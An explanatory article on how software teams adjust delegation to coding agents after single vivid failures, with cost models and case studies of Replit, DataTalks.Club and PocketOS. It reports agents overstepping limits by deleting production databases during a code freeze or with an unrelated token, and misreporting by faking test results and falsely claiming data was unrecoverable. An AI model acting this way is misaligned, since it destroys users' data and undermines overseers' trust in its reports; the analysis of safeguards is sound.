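# How single vivid agent failures shift delegation decisions in software teams

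## Delegating to coding agents, and what a calibrated response to a failure would be

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and calls outside services to carry out a software task. A developer describes the task in ordinary language, such as fixing the search box on a customer page, and the agent reads the code, changes it, runs the tests and reports back. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two common examples. Earlier coding assistants proposed lines of code for a person to accept, whereas an agent's commands take effect immediately on any machine or service it can reach.

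Most of those commands are harmless, and teams use agents because they save time. Occasionally one of the commands wipes a database that paying customers depend on. Several such cases became widely known in 2025 and 2026, and after each one, the team involved and many onlookers had to decide what to let agents do. A team can pull back too far, not far enough, or by about the right amount. Judging which it has done takes some care, because the same new rule may be sensible in one team and an overreaction in another.

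### What a team hands over

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes delegation as a transfer of authority to carry out a task and considerable discretion over how to do it, since a request to fix some code leaves most of the steps open. In a software team, how much authority and discretion an agent gets depends on which tasks it is given, its credentials, its access to production, the approval mode and the code review that follows.

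*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half gave agents high autonomy in testing (53%) and documentation (51%), compared with 34% in planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, while differences between activities explained 2.1%. A team's apparent policy on delegation may therefore be little more than the sum of its members' habits.

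Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a program into other systems. An agent that finds a token in a configuration file can do whatever the token permits, which may include deleting a database, whether or not anyone meant to grant that power. The worst place to discover this is production, the live systems and data that customers use. A team can keep an agent out of production with separate credentials or with a sandbox, a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces. OpenAI's Codex manual page, *Agent approvals & security*, describes two layers of control. The sandbox sets what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy sets when it has to stop and ask. By default, the sandbox on a developer's own machine lets the agent write only to the current workspace and blocks network access.

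A permission prompt asks a person to approve an agent's action before it runs. In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic, the agent stops for approval before most file edits, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network requests. Other modes let the agent act without asking each time. One automatically approves file edits and common file commands inside the working folder. Another, auto mode, passes the decision to a second AI model, which by default blocks production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage and commands such as terraform destroy, which can delete a whole set of servers and databases at once. A bypass mode skips nearly all checks. Teams can also write deny rules, which block a named action in every mode. Prompts protect only if people read them, and users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in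 Claude Code* (2026).

Code review is the last check, in which a person reads the changed code before it joins the product. It catches faulty code, but an agent may delete something without leaving a trace in the code. Even among developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Of all respondents, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, 53% restricted what agents could access, and half added human review for high-risk changes.

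### Vivid failures and three responses to them

A vivid failure is a single agent error that people recall easily because it was dramatic, costly or widely told. Most agent errors are not vivid, and companies don't rewrite their rules over something like a malformed command. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 real sessions and catalogues many small annoyances, such as an agent taking a question for an instruction or adding infrastructure that nobody wanted. Such overreach made up 10.20% of the symptoms, while operational errors, such as incorrect paths and malformed commands, made up 2.87%. The agents corrected about a fifth of the operational errors themselves.

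After a vivid failure, a team may overcorrect by cutting delegation more, or for longer, than the evidence from the failure supports. It may undercorrect by leaving delegation or safeguards as they were, or letting them drift back, even though the failure showed a hazard worth removing. In a calibrated response, the size, target and duration of the change match what the failure revealed about how often such failures happen, how much damage they do and what causes them. A team can make both errors together, for example by banning agents from all work for a month and then readmitting them with the same unrestricted access token.

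To judge the size of a change, an observer needs to compare the number of tasks delegated, the share of sessions in each approval mode, and the credentials within the agent's reach before and after the failure. A change is well targeted if it affects whatever did the damage. Requiring two people to review all agent-written code, for example, does nothing about a token that can delete databases. Other changes address the cause less reliably than they appear to. A Claude Code user in auto mode can tell the agent in conversation not to deploy anything, and the checking model will enforce this, but Anthropic warns that the instruction can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. A deny rule avoids this problem because it stays in place. Judging how long a change lasts takes months of records, since a restriction can remain after the reason for it is gone, and a safeguard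 can lapse with one click on "don't ask again".

Judging a team's reaction to a failure requires a baseline, and baselines for coding agents keep changing. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers reported using agents and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 that put the figure at 59%. With use growing that fast, a team whose delegation stays flat after a failure may be delegating less than it would have without the failure. Vendors also change default settings. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic started new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans in auto mode unless the customer had set another default, so a team could delegate more in September than in July without anyone deciding to. A comparison with similar teams that had no failure would separate these background changes from a reaction to the failure.

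Few teams could supply the data, since only 20% of Wu's respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Memory is a poor substitute. In a study of 73 experienced users, Mittal and colleagues found that unprompted recollections did not reliably show how common different failures were.

### What one failure can prove

When an agent deletes a production database, the team learns something about how often agents do such things and about what its own systems permit. One event changes the estimated rate only slightly if a great deal of experience already supports that estimate. But it does prove that the systems contain a hazard path, a chain of steps by which an ordinary task can end in serious harm, for instance through a token that can delete production. Hundreds of sessions without an incident could not have ruled out such a path. If an agent goes down the path once in 2,000 sessions on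 average, a team has a 78% chance of completing 500 sessions without seeing it happen.

The best evidence for treating the two separately comes from *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt publicly reported agent failures offline, nearly always in at least two versions. One version contained the cause that the report blamed, and a matched control lacked only that cause. Agents built on five current models then worked on the same task in both versions, and a program checked the end state for harm, because agents sometimes misreport their own actions. Across 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents, the agents did the reported damage in 18% to 33% of runs with the blamed cause, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of runs without it.

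One reconstruction is based on a 2025 deletion by Replit's coding agent. The agent being tested has to repair a broken search in a project whose tests use the live site's database. Running the tests to check the repair, which is normally good practice, wipes 1,206 production records. The models wiped the records in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the records survived in all 15 sessions.

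These percentages don't measure the risk on an average working day, because Wang and colleagues started from incidents that had already gone wrong and put the hazard in the agent's way. In ordinary work, the chance of harm is roughly the chance that the agent meets a hazard multiplied by the chance that it then does harm. Better models lower the second chance, and it does seem to be falling for some mistakes. In 51 of the 108 rebuilds, none of the five models did any harm in the main runs, and the researchers could reproduce the harm in 23 of those, with the rebuild unchanged, only by substituting older or weaker models. Removing a hazard lowers the chance of meeting one, whichever model the team adopts next.

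The rate also depends on the set-up around the agent, so a team cannot assume that another team's rate applies to its own agent. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope actions was 0.0% when the test scenarios included a declaration of consent and 17.1% when the researchers removed it.

### A worked example

Suppose a team believes that its agent commits one destructive act per 2,000 sessions, that each such act costs $50,000, and that each session saves $60 of a developer's time. The expected loss is $25 per session, so delegation leaves the team $35 ahead per session on average. Delegation would lose money on average if destructive acts became more frequent than about one in 833 sessions, the rate at which the expected loss reaches $60.

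The invented rate is at least plausible in its order of magnitude. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks at OpenAI produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by the company's GPT-6 Astra model, or about one in 1,600. But those flags cover more than deletions, and OpenAI's tasks may not resemble anyone else's.

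Over the next 500 sessions the agent deletes a database once. If the old estimate of one deletion in 2,000 sessions were exactly right, 22% of teams would still see at least one in 500 sessions. A shaken team might overlook this and rely only on the new rate of one in 500, which implies an expected loss of $100 a session. How far the team should revise its estimate depends on how much experience the old one was based on.

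Statisticians can express such a belief as a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible failure rates whose shape depends on two numbers. The first acts as a count of failures and the second as a count of clean sessions. The estimated rate is the first number divided by the sum of both. After new sessions, the team adds the new failures to the first number and the new clean sessions to the second. These numbers can include evidence from a vendor's tests or other people's experience as well as the team's own, and they can be fractions.

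A prior is the belief a team holds before seeing the new evidence. A team with a strong prior holds Beta(1, 1999), as if it had already watched 2,000 sessions and seen one failure. The 500 new sessions add one failure and 499 clean runs, bringing the totals to 2 failures and 2,498 clean runs. The new estimated failure rate is 2/2,500, or one in 1,250. At $50,000 per failure, the expected loss is $40 a session, so delegation still pays by $20 a session.

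A team with a weak prior, Beta(0.1, 199.9), starts from the same estimate of one failure in 2,000 sessions (0.1/200), but with only 200 sessions' worth of experience behind it. The same news brings its tally to 1.1 failures in 700 sessions, or about one in 636. Its expected loss rises to about $79 a session, and delegation now loses the team about $19 a session. For a large company whose estimate rested on ten failures in 20,000 sessions, the expected loss would rise only from $25 to about $27.

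So two teams can begin with the same estimate, suffer the same deletion and correctly reach opposite conclusions. If one keeps delegating and the other stops, that difference alone doesn't show that either has made a mistake.

If both teams remove the agent's permission to delete, each session costs $1 more in inconvenience, but a destructive act does only $2,000 of damage. For the team with the strong prior, the expected loss per session is 2/2,500 of $2,000, or $1.60. Together with the $1, this reduces the $60 saving per session by $2.60, to $57.40. The same calculation gives the other values in the last column.

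| Belief about the rate | Estimated rate | Expected loss per session, delete rights kept | Net gain per session, delete rights kept | Net gain per session, delete rights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 1 in 2,000 | $25 | $35 | $58 |
| After it, strong prior | 1 in 1,250 | $40 | $20 | $57.40 |
| After it, weak prior | 1 in 636 | about $79 | about −$19 | about $56 |

Without delete rights, delegation is profitable under both priors and would remain so until destructive acts occurred in about one session in 34. The teams therefore don't need to resolve their disagreement about how often these acts occur, which 500 sessions could not settle anyway. For either team, banning agents altogether would be an overcorrection because it would forgo $56 or $57 a session, while continuing to delegate with delete rights in place would be an undercorrection.

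The restriction would also have been worthwhile from the first day, since it raises the gain from $35 to $58. A team without it had most likely never noticed that its agent could delete production, and learning this is more valuable to the team than the revised rate.

When no cheap restriction exists, the length of a pause also matters. The team with the weak prior would then be right to pause, and it would need 217 more clean sessions to bring its expected loss back under $60, but it can't collect any while it has stopped delegating. Unless it runs the agent somewhere harmless, such as on a copy of the database, a pause that was justified at the start can continue indefinitely with no new evidence to support it.

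### Where the arithmetic runs out

The $50,000 in the example is an average, and a single deletion reveals little about an average when rare cases are far worse. Suppose one destructive act in 100 costs $10 million and the rest cost $50,000 each. The average loss is then $149,500, the expected loss is about $75 a session at the original rate, and delegation with delete rights was never worth it. The team would run 200,000 sessions, on average, before seeing a $10 million loss. The worst harm may also come from something other than deletion. On a ten-point scale of harm that Anthropic used to grade sessions, deleting rows from a production database rates a 7, while a 10 means company-wide, irreversible harm, such as leaking all of a company's source code. Removing delete rights does nothing to prevent such a leak. The average is also a poor guide for a firm that a single incident could put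 out of business. Even while promoting auto mode, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Models change every few months, and a tally from an old model only partly applies to a new one. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the new GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than its predecessor GPT-5.5, though still rarely. By September, OpenAI was describing GPT-6 Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions. A team might reasonably count each session with an old model as a tenth of a session with the new one. The fraction is arbitrary, but it would turn a strong prior, Beta(1, 1999), into a weak one, Beta(0.1, 199.9). By the same reasoning, a retired model's failure becomes a weaker reason to restrict its successors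 with each upgrade, but a token that can delete production remains as dangerous as before.

Teams also hear about each other's failures. In *The Agentic Blast Radius*, the blogger Vaughan (2026) collected reports from users of GPT-5.6 Sol, including a chief executive who lost nearly every file on a Mac and a developer who lost a production database after the agent decided to run "destructive integration tests". All the reported cases involved full-access mode with no sandbox. A team can't calculate a failure rate from reports like these, because they omit the total number of sessions and the dramatic ones spread most widely. The team also shouldn't count them as independent events, because the users were all running the same model, and a flaw in it can affect many of them in the same week. But the reports do point to a way that files can be lost, and a team that has never lost one can check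 in a few minutes whether its own agents run with full access.

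## Replit and SaaStr, 2025: a user who came back within days

The best-known deletion of 2025 happened to Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community and events business for software founders. In July 2025 Lemkin, who is not a developer, was trying out Replit, a platform where people build and host apps by describing them to a coding agent ("vibe coding"). He posted about the experiment almost daily and kept writing about Replit into 2026, so his posts record his delegation decisions from before the failure to long after it.

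### The deletion

Lemkin wrote on 12 July that he had built a prototype in a few hours, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). By 17 July he had run up $607.70 in charges in three and a half days, on top of a $25 monthly plan. He expected to spend $8,000 a month at that rate and said he wasn't even mad about it.

Lemkin's project was a database of business contacts. On 18 July he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and false test results, and then he found that it had deleted the production database. The deletion removed 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company records, according to SaaStr's website. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the code, and had repeated the order in capital letters. But the freeze was only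 an instruction in the chat, and nothing in the platform enforced it.

According to the same account, the deletion began when a database query came back empty and the agent responded by running destructive commands. The commands affected live data because Replit at the time gave each app a single database for both development and real use, which Lemkin had not known. The agent wrote to him that it had "panicked", and Fortune quotes it as confessing to destroying "months of work", though the project was about a week old.

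The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July he reported that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, had worked. He had nearly lost the data for good by believing the agent, and he told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim next time.

### From "never" to "for now"

On 18 July, Lemkin wrote "I will never trust @Replit again" in a post that NDTV reproduces. He was using it again the next day. On 20 July he tried to impose another code freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds of his first request. He carried on and learned that Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test (an automatic check on a small piece of code) without deleting a database. He concluded that the service was not ready for the non-technical founders it was aimed at.

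The same day, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, promised a refund and a postmortem, and announced several fixes. Lemkin replied, according to SFist, "Mega improvements - love it!" Two days later he explained why he was staying. He wrote that he was no fan of the company, but that the app still had advantages for now, first of all that he already knew it. He had tried a competitor the day before. He also warned that agents "cannot be trusted" and that anyone using one needs to know exactly what data it can touch.

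His distrust was apparently sincere, but it barely affected whether he used the tool. If surveyed on 18 July, he would have said he was leaving, but usage logs would have shown a pause of only about a day. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human to a better-performing algorithm after seeing the algorithm err. He didn't face that choice, because he had no developer to go back to. He could use this agent, use another one or give up on building the app.

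Over the following months, Lemkin delegated more. SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production*, written around the end of that summer, describes three public apps and an internal tool. SaaStr's *The Day AI Agents Stopped Being Tools and Became My Team* (2025), in which Lemkin calls Replit's agent a member of the team, reports more than ten apps in production by late 2025. The count had passed twelve by spring 2026. He later stopped for about 90 days, but SaaStr's *I Vibe Coded 10 Apps Used Almost a Million Times* attributes this to exhaustion from building software for two hours a day alongside his other work. A colleague built two more apps during the break.

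### What Replit repaired

The most important fix was to give each app separate databases for development and live data. Tessl reports that the feature arrived on 21 July, the Monday after Masad's announcement. It was still in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, and it did not reach every existing app at once. In *Development Database?*, a thread on Replit's user forum, a customer asks why an app's only database, full of real users' data, is suddenly labelled "Development Database". The reply was that Replit had so far changed only the display and would soon move existing apps to separate databases.

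According to Replit's current documentation, *Development and production*, the agent cannot modify the production database, though for most apps it can read a copy. The platform enforces this limit, so it holds even if the agent ignores its instructions or the user approves everything without reading. Part of the old arrangement remained for almost a year. Anyone who had copied an older app got a copy connected to the original's database, and Replit did not shut down the last of these shared databases until 8 June 2026.

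An agent's work can still affect live data when the user publishes an update. If the agent has removed a column from the development database, publishing removes it from the live one too. Replit flags changes that could destroy data, offers a test on a copy, and waits for the user's approval, so the protection again depends on somebody reading a prompt. A user who renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when asked loses the data in it. The restriction on the agent covers the database that Replit manages, but some apps use one hosted elsewhere.

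Rollback already worked, so it needed less repair. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described it, including its effect on databases, but neither Lemkin nor the agent seemed to know this. Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025) announced that the agent could now consult the company's documentation, and that a redesigned display made it easier to tell the two databases apart. A week later, Replit's *August 8, 2025* (2025) announced suggestions for when to roll back. Live databases now have a separate recovery method that can restore them to an earlier moment. On the Core plan, it reaches back seven days, according to Replit's *Data recovery*.

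Masad had also promised a planning mode, in which a user could discuss a project with the agent without risking the code. Replit (2025) released it on 5 September. It answered part of the complaint about code freezes, but Lemkin doubted that it would enforce one. More recently, Replit's *Plan vs build mode* tells users to ask for a plan in plain language, "without a separate mode", and to say explicitly if they don't want the agent to start building. This partly returns to the kind of control that failed in July 2025, an instruction that the agent is supposed to follow. With the databases separated, a similar misunderstanding should produce some unwanted code but leave the customer records intact.

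### What Lemkin withheld, and for how long

In posts from the months after the deletion, Lemkin described the limits he set on his use of Replit. He kept SaaStr.com, with more than ten years of articles, on WordPress, and wrote in *The brutal truth* that he would not trust any vibe-coding platform with it. He used Replit for the new homepage, at a separate address, SaaStr.ai. If the agent wrecked that site, the articles and their search rankings would survive.

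He also stopped giving the agent complicated logic. For a start-up valuation calculator, he analysed more than 4,000 investment deals in Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant, and tested the resulting formulas before involving Replit. He then gave the agent three finished tables, and it built an interface around them. For an advice chatbot, the agent built little more than a frame around a service that SaaStr was already running.

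Some of these limits had causes other than the deletion. The contact database had a custom login system that broke and leaked data, which is why Lemkin recommends the login services built into the platforms. He recovered the app's records but still hadn't launched it by the end of the summer, because he did not understand its design and could not secure it. A rounding error in the calculator then shifted the valuations of deals under $5 million by 37% and took three weeks to find. No newspaper covered that error, though it reached people using the product.

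By about September he had turned his experience into rules. SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* advises readers to collect as little personal data as possible, test everything the agent claims to have finished, and roll back at least once a day during active development. The guide also shows that he was still delegating a lot. He had published 22 updates to SaaStr.ai in 17 days, and his apps included an events site and a system for grading applications from conference speakers. His rules restrict tasks and data and require a lot of checking afterwards, but they don't mention approving the agent's actions one at a time. It was Replit that restricted the agent's database permissions.

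The limits on data loosened in 2026. A marketing system that SaaStr built on Replit reads from WordPress and from SaaStr's customer records in Salesforce, according to a post on SaaStr's site, and by another account it now launches campaigns on its own. A second system manages sponsor contracts in a business worth more than $10 million. Both systems are products of the coding agent rather than the agent itself, but that distinction has blurred. SaaStr's *How to Build Your Own AI VP of Marketing* describes an "operator layer" in which the agent in the editor used to build the app also does analysis and contacts customers. SaaStr's *A Deep Dive with the Replit Team on Our Agents* credits the quality of one such customer email partly to the agent's access to the full attendee database.

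### Whether he came back too soon

When Lemkin resumed on 19 July, Replit had not yet announced any repair, so the agent could presumably have deleted the same database again that afternoon. But he now knew that a rollback worked, so another deletion would likely have lost him some hours of work rather than the whole project. That may have been an acceptable risk for an unfinished app with no customers, but it would have been undercorrection for a business with live orders, especially as he admits he had no manual backups.

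The case for staying became much stronger once the databases were separate, because the agent could no longer do damage the same way. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt a Replit deletion offline, a similar separation kept the records safe in every session. If Lemkin had given up Replit at that point, he would have lost the later apps and protected himself mainly from a hazard the company had already removed. The separation did not address the agent's false statements, but he responded to those by making a habit of checking, which is at least aimed at the right problem. His return looks roughly calibrated, though it began two or three days early.

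The loosening of 2026 is harder to assess. An agent with access to the attendee database could delete the records, but the greater danger is that it will leak them or send something foolish to thousands of people, and a development database doesn't protect against that. Better models may justify part of the change. The deletion involved Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack, and Lemkin says the tools became far more capable after Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025. But he bases his argument on revenue and hours saved, and neither would reveal a rare and expensive error before it happened.

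The Stack was sceptical, calling the app a "pet project", questioning whether "production" was the right word for it, and noting that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts. This is a fair objection to treating the deletion as a business disaster, but it has less bearing on the hazard, since other Replit customers had real users' data in the same kind of shared database.

Lemkin's writing is better evidence of what he handed to the agent than of how well the agent did. His later enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat because of his ties to Replit. He gave a talk there, and the company published a customer story in which he calls its product the coolest application he had used in a decade. In May 2026 Replit taught more than ten classes at SaaStr's annual conference, where Masad appeared on stage with him. The usage figures in his posts are also hard to reconcile. The guide from about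 September gives SaaStr.ai 15,000 to 20,000 users a month, whereas later posts give it 500,000 in its first 45 days.

He was also an unusual customer because his complaint reached a large audience, and the chief executive answered it in public after a weekend of repairs. A less prominent user might have waited longer for a fix, and a user who quit after a deletion would have had little reason to write about Replit for the next year.

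## DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, 2026: two deleted databases and two diagnoses

In 2026 two more founders lost production databases to coding agents and published detailed accounts. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the data-science teaching community DataTalks.Club, blamed himself and rewrote his own rules. Jer Crane, whose company PocketOS makes software for car-rental firms, blamed two vendors and told them what to change. Like Lemkin after the Replit deletion, neither gave up on agents.

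### How a clean-up deleted a course platform

More than 100,000 people have signed up for DataTalks.Club's free courses. Their homework, projects and leaderboard entries were in a database on Amazon Web Services (AWS). Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a tool he also teaches. A Terraform user writes files describing the servers, networks and databases that should exist. `terraform plan` lists the changes needed to match those files, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything Terraform has on record.

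Without that record, called the state file, Terraform treats the infrastructure as not yet built and plans to create all of it again. If someone swaps in a different state file, the same destroy command deletes different resources.

Grigorev describes the incident in his newsletter, alexeyondata, in a post titled *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. On the evening of 26 February, he was using Claude Code to move the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. The agent advised him to give the new project its own Terraform setup. He instead added the site to the setup that ran the course platform, because sharing a private network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

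Grigorev had recently changed laptops, and the Terraform state file was still on the old one, though he thought it was in S3, Amazon's file storage. Without it, Terraform planned to build everything from scratch. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled that the plan listed a hundred new resources when he had expected five or six. He was running Claude Code in the mode that skips permission prompts, so the agent was already applying the plan. By the time he stopped it, it had created some duplicate resources.

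He asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, using Amazon's command-line tool. He later said he had also told it to leave production alone and show him a list first. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the two sets of resources. He did not notice the agent unpack the archive and replace the current state file with the one describing production. The agent then reported that it could not finish the deletions one by one and would run `terraform destroy`, which it called "cleaner and simpler".

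Grigorev saw this and let it go ahead, still thinking the state file listed only duplicates. At about 11 pm the command deleted the course platform's database, servers and network, along with two and a half years of student submissions.

He was calm at first, since AWS made a backup every night at 2 am. But deleting the database had also deleted its automatic backups, which he hadn't expected. Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to his AWS bill. Amazon's staff answered in 40 minutes and found a snapshot (a saved copy of the database) that he couldn't see in his console. They restored the database 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. He wrote that without the snapshot, the data for older courses would have been lost permanently.

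### What Grigorev changed, and what lasted

He began adding safeguards while he was still waiting for Amazon. The table sorts everything he announced by type and compares it with what he later told Rootly.

| Change announced after the deletion | Type | In the later interview |
|---|---|---|
| Agents no longer run Terraform commands, and Grigorev runs every destructive one himself | Less delegation | No mention |
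| Claude Code can no longer execute commands automatically or write files in Terraform work | Fewer permissions | No mention |
| Grigorev reads every Terraform plan before running it | More human checking | No mention |
| Deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS | Fewer permissions | In place |
| Backups in S3, outside Terraform's control | Better backups | In place, with a nightly export |
| S3 keeps earlier versions of backup files | Better backups | No mention |
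| A nightly job restores a backup and runs a query on it | Better backups | He describes a script that turns the exported files back into a database |
| The state file moves to S3 | None of the four: it removes the cause of the duplicates | No mention |
| Separate AWS accounts for development and production in the new project (under consideration) | Fewer permissions | Not adopted; the new project has its own Terraform setup instead |

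The safeguards Grigorev describes in the interview all work without anyone paying attention. He doesn't mention the three rules that restrict the agent's part in Terraform work or require him to read something. He may still follow them, since a person asked about guardrails may just list the things he built. But he also told Rootly that he didn't want to go back to the old way of working, because agents save so much time. He said that an agent should have no access to a production database at all, but that he accepts the trade-off in his own case, so his agents can apparently still reach production in some way.

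Most of the changes would have helped. With the state file in S3, Terraform would not have created the duplicates. Deletion protection would have stopped the destroy command from removing the database, and an independent backup would have saved him a day of waiting for Amazon. Human checking is less certain to have helped, because Grigorev was already watching. Given what he believed about the state file, he would probably have approved the destroy command if prompted. Terraform normally lists what it is about to delete and asks for confirmation, and that list would have included the course database. But Grigorev's timeline describes the command that wiped the platform as "auto-approve", which skipped this step. His rule about reading plans is therefore better than a general rule about approving commands, as long as he follows it.

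The cut in delegation was narrow. The newsletter issue that announced the ban also reports that Claude Code had helped him update workshop material that week, though it needed "quite a bit of guidance". Three weeks after the deletion, he told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, that AI assistants were great and saved a lot of time. He lost little by taking the agent off one dangerous tool that he can operate himself, so it is hard to call this an overcorrection.

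Lifting the ban later would not necessarily be an undercorrection either, now that the other safeguards exist. Some risk would remain, though. He acknowledges that deletion protection can be switched off from the command line, and an agent with broad enough AWS credentials could do that. He also kept everything in one AWS account, so the same credentials may also give access to the backups.

### A token in an unrelated file

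PocketOS lost its database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company was using Cursor, a code editor whose built-in agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and hosted its product on Railway, a cloud provider. The most detailed account is Crane's post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a practice copy of the product, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk on Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do this it needed a Railway access token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's team had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete production data.

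The agent used the token to send Railway a single deletion request. It had guessed that the request would affect only staging, but the volume held the production database. Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. The backups were on the same volume and were lost too, and the most recent one Crane could still recover was three months old.

The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

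When Crane wrote his post, he had waited 30 hours for Railway to say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS was already running again, with three months of records missing, so the 30 hours of chaos described in news coverage were not a 30-hour outage. The full data came back on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said in Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that the recovery took 30 minutes once Cooper stepped in. Most of the delay was therefore in reaching someone who could do it.

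### What Crane blamed and what Railway changed

Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. He called the incident a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a backup-architecture failure. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but they had not worked. He considered Railway's failures arguably worse because they were flaws in the platform's design and affected every customer with production data on it. The day before the deletion, Railway had been promoting a new way to connect AI agents to its service. Crane put off discussing the model's own responsibility.

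He did publish what he called the agent's confession, in which it wrote that it had "violated every principle I was given". The confession is striking, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because the agent wrote it afterwards in answer to a question. The safety rule it quotes is also narrower than the confession implies. The rule forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code. The agent had instead sent a request to a cloud provider, which the rule, read literally, may not cover.

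Crane ended with five sensible demands for vendors. They should require a confirmation that an agent cannot give by itself, let customers limit what each token can do, store backups away from the original data, publish recovery times, and stop relying on written instructions to the model as their only safeguard. He listed his own next steps as restoring data, contacting lawyers and documenting everything, but included no new rule for how PocketOS would use agents.

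Railway responded on 28 April with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. Customers could already undo deletions made through Railway's website for 48 hours, but not deletions made through the older route that the agent used. Railway extended the 48-hour window to that route and also postponed the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab wrote that the company keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, whether or not a customer sets up backups.

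The two accounts conflict over whether customers could restrict Railway tokens. Crane wrote that nobody could restrict one by operation, environment or resource. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit a token to a single project and environment, but Railway's setup steps made it too easy to create one with access to the whole account. Railway promised to make the choice clearer. Both accounts may be partly right. Abdelwahab describes no token that permits some operations and forbids others, except in a login system for outside apps, so Crane probably couldn't have made one that only changed domains. But a token limited to the right project and environment might have kept the agent away from production.

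Abdelwahab's claim that the same thing can't happen again is too strong. An agent with the same token could still request the deletion, though the customer would have two days to notice and undo it. His post is also partly an advertisement, since it recommends Railway's own agent tools as safer. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no comparable statement from Cursor or Anthropic at the time.

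Crane's anger at Railway faded quickly. On Saturday he told readers to reconsider using the company, but after the recovery he wrote that he had always loved its tools and wanted to help improve them. On Tuesday, four days after the deletion, he told Leib that he would keep using AI "every day for everything we're doing", and added that he had thought he was protected. This was a statement of intent, and it does not establish which permissions his agents had afterward.

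### How the diagnosis steers the response

Grigorev concluded that he had relied too much on an agent and on backups he had never properly tested, so he took the agent off Terraform and rebuilt the backups. Crane concluded that his suppliers had sold him unsafe products, and the changes were mainly to a supplier's settings. In both cases, the changes matched the diagnosis. Customers in a Railway forum thread, sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, show the same pattern on a small scale. One read Crane's post as a warning about backups and added an extra set. Another thought that anyone who didn't leave a production key in a random file "should be fine".

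Two founders and a forum thread are too little evidence to show how often this happens, and some of the influence may run the other way. Grigorev could change any part of his setup in an evening, but Crane couldn't control how Railway handled a deletion request. Crane also answered to paying customers and had contacted lawyers, which gave him a reason not to dwell on his own mistakes in public. Neither man wrote a blameless postmortem, a review that looks for causes in the system rather than a person to punish, although Grigorev came close by listing repairs along with his own errors.

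Grigorev's change of emphasis is better evidence, because the person and the incident stay the same. In his first account, he faulted himself for over-relying on the agent, and he initially concluded that agents would no longer execute Terraform commands. He later told Rootly that the real problem was a process that let the agent reach production at all, and he listed protections, backups and a separate setup as safeguards.

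Each diagnosis can leave a hazard in place. If Grigorev had stopped at blaming himself, he would have resolved to be more careful but kept a database that one command could delete. Crane's diagnosis led to a useful repair for every Railway customer. But another powerful token could be sitting in another unrelated file, and its provider may have no 48-hour delay. If PocketOS went back to daily use without searching for such tokens and keeping its own offsite backups, it undercorrected.

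### Were these ordinary access-control failures?

Many commentators thought the role of AI was overstated. *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI* (Boran, 2026) cites with some sympathy a viral remark that the disaster was entirely Crane's fault. The podcast episode *Claude deletes a company but it's not really Claude's fault* blames a plain-text file of credentials, backups stored beside the data, and a token with far too much power. Such a token violates least privilege, the basic rule of access control that each person or program gets only the access its job requires. The episode still holds the agent responsible for breaking its instructions.

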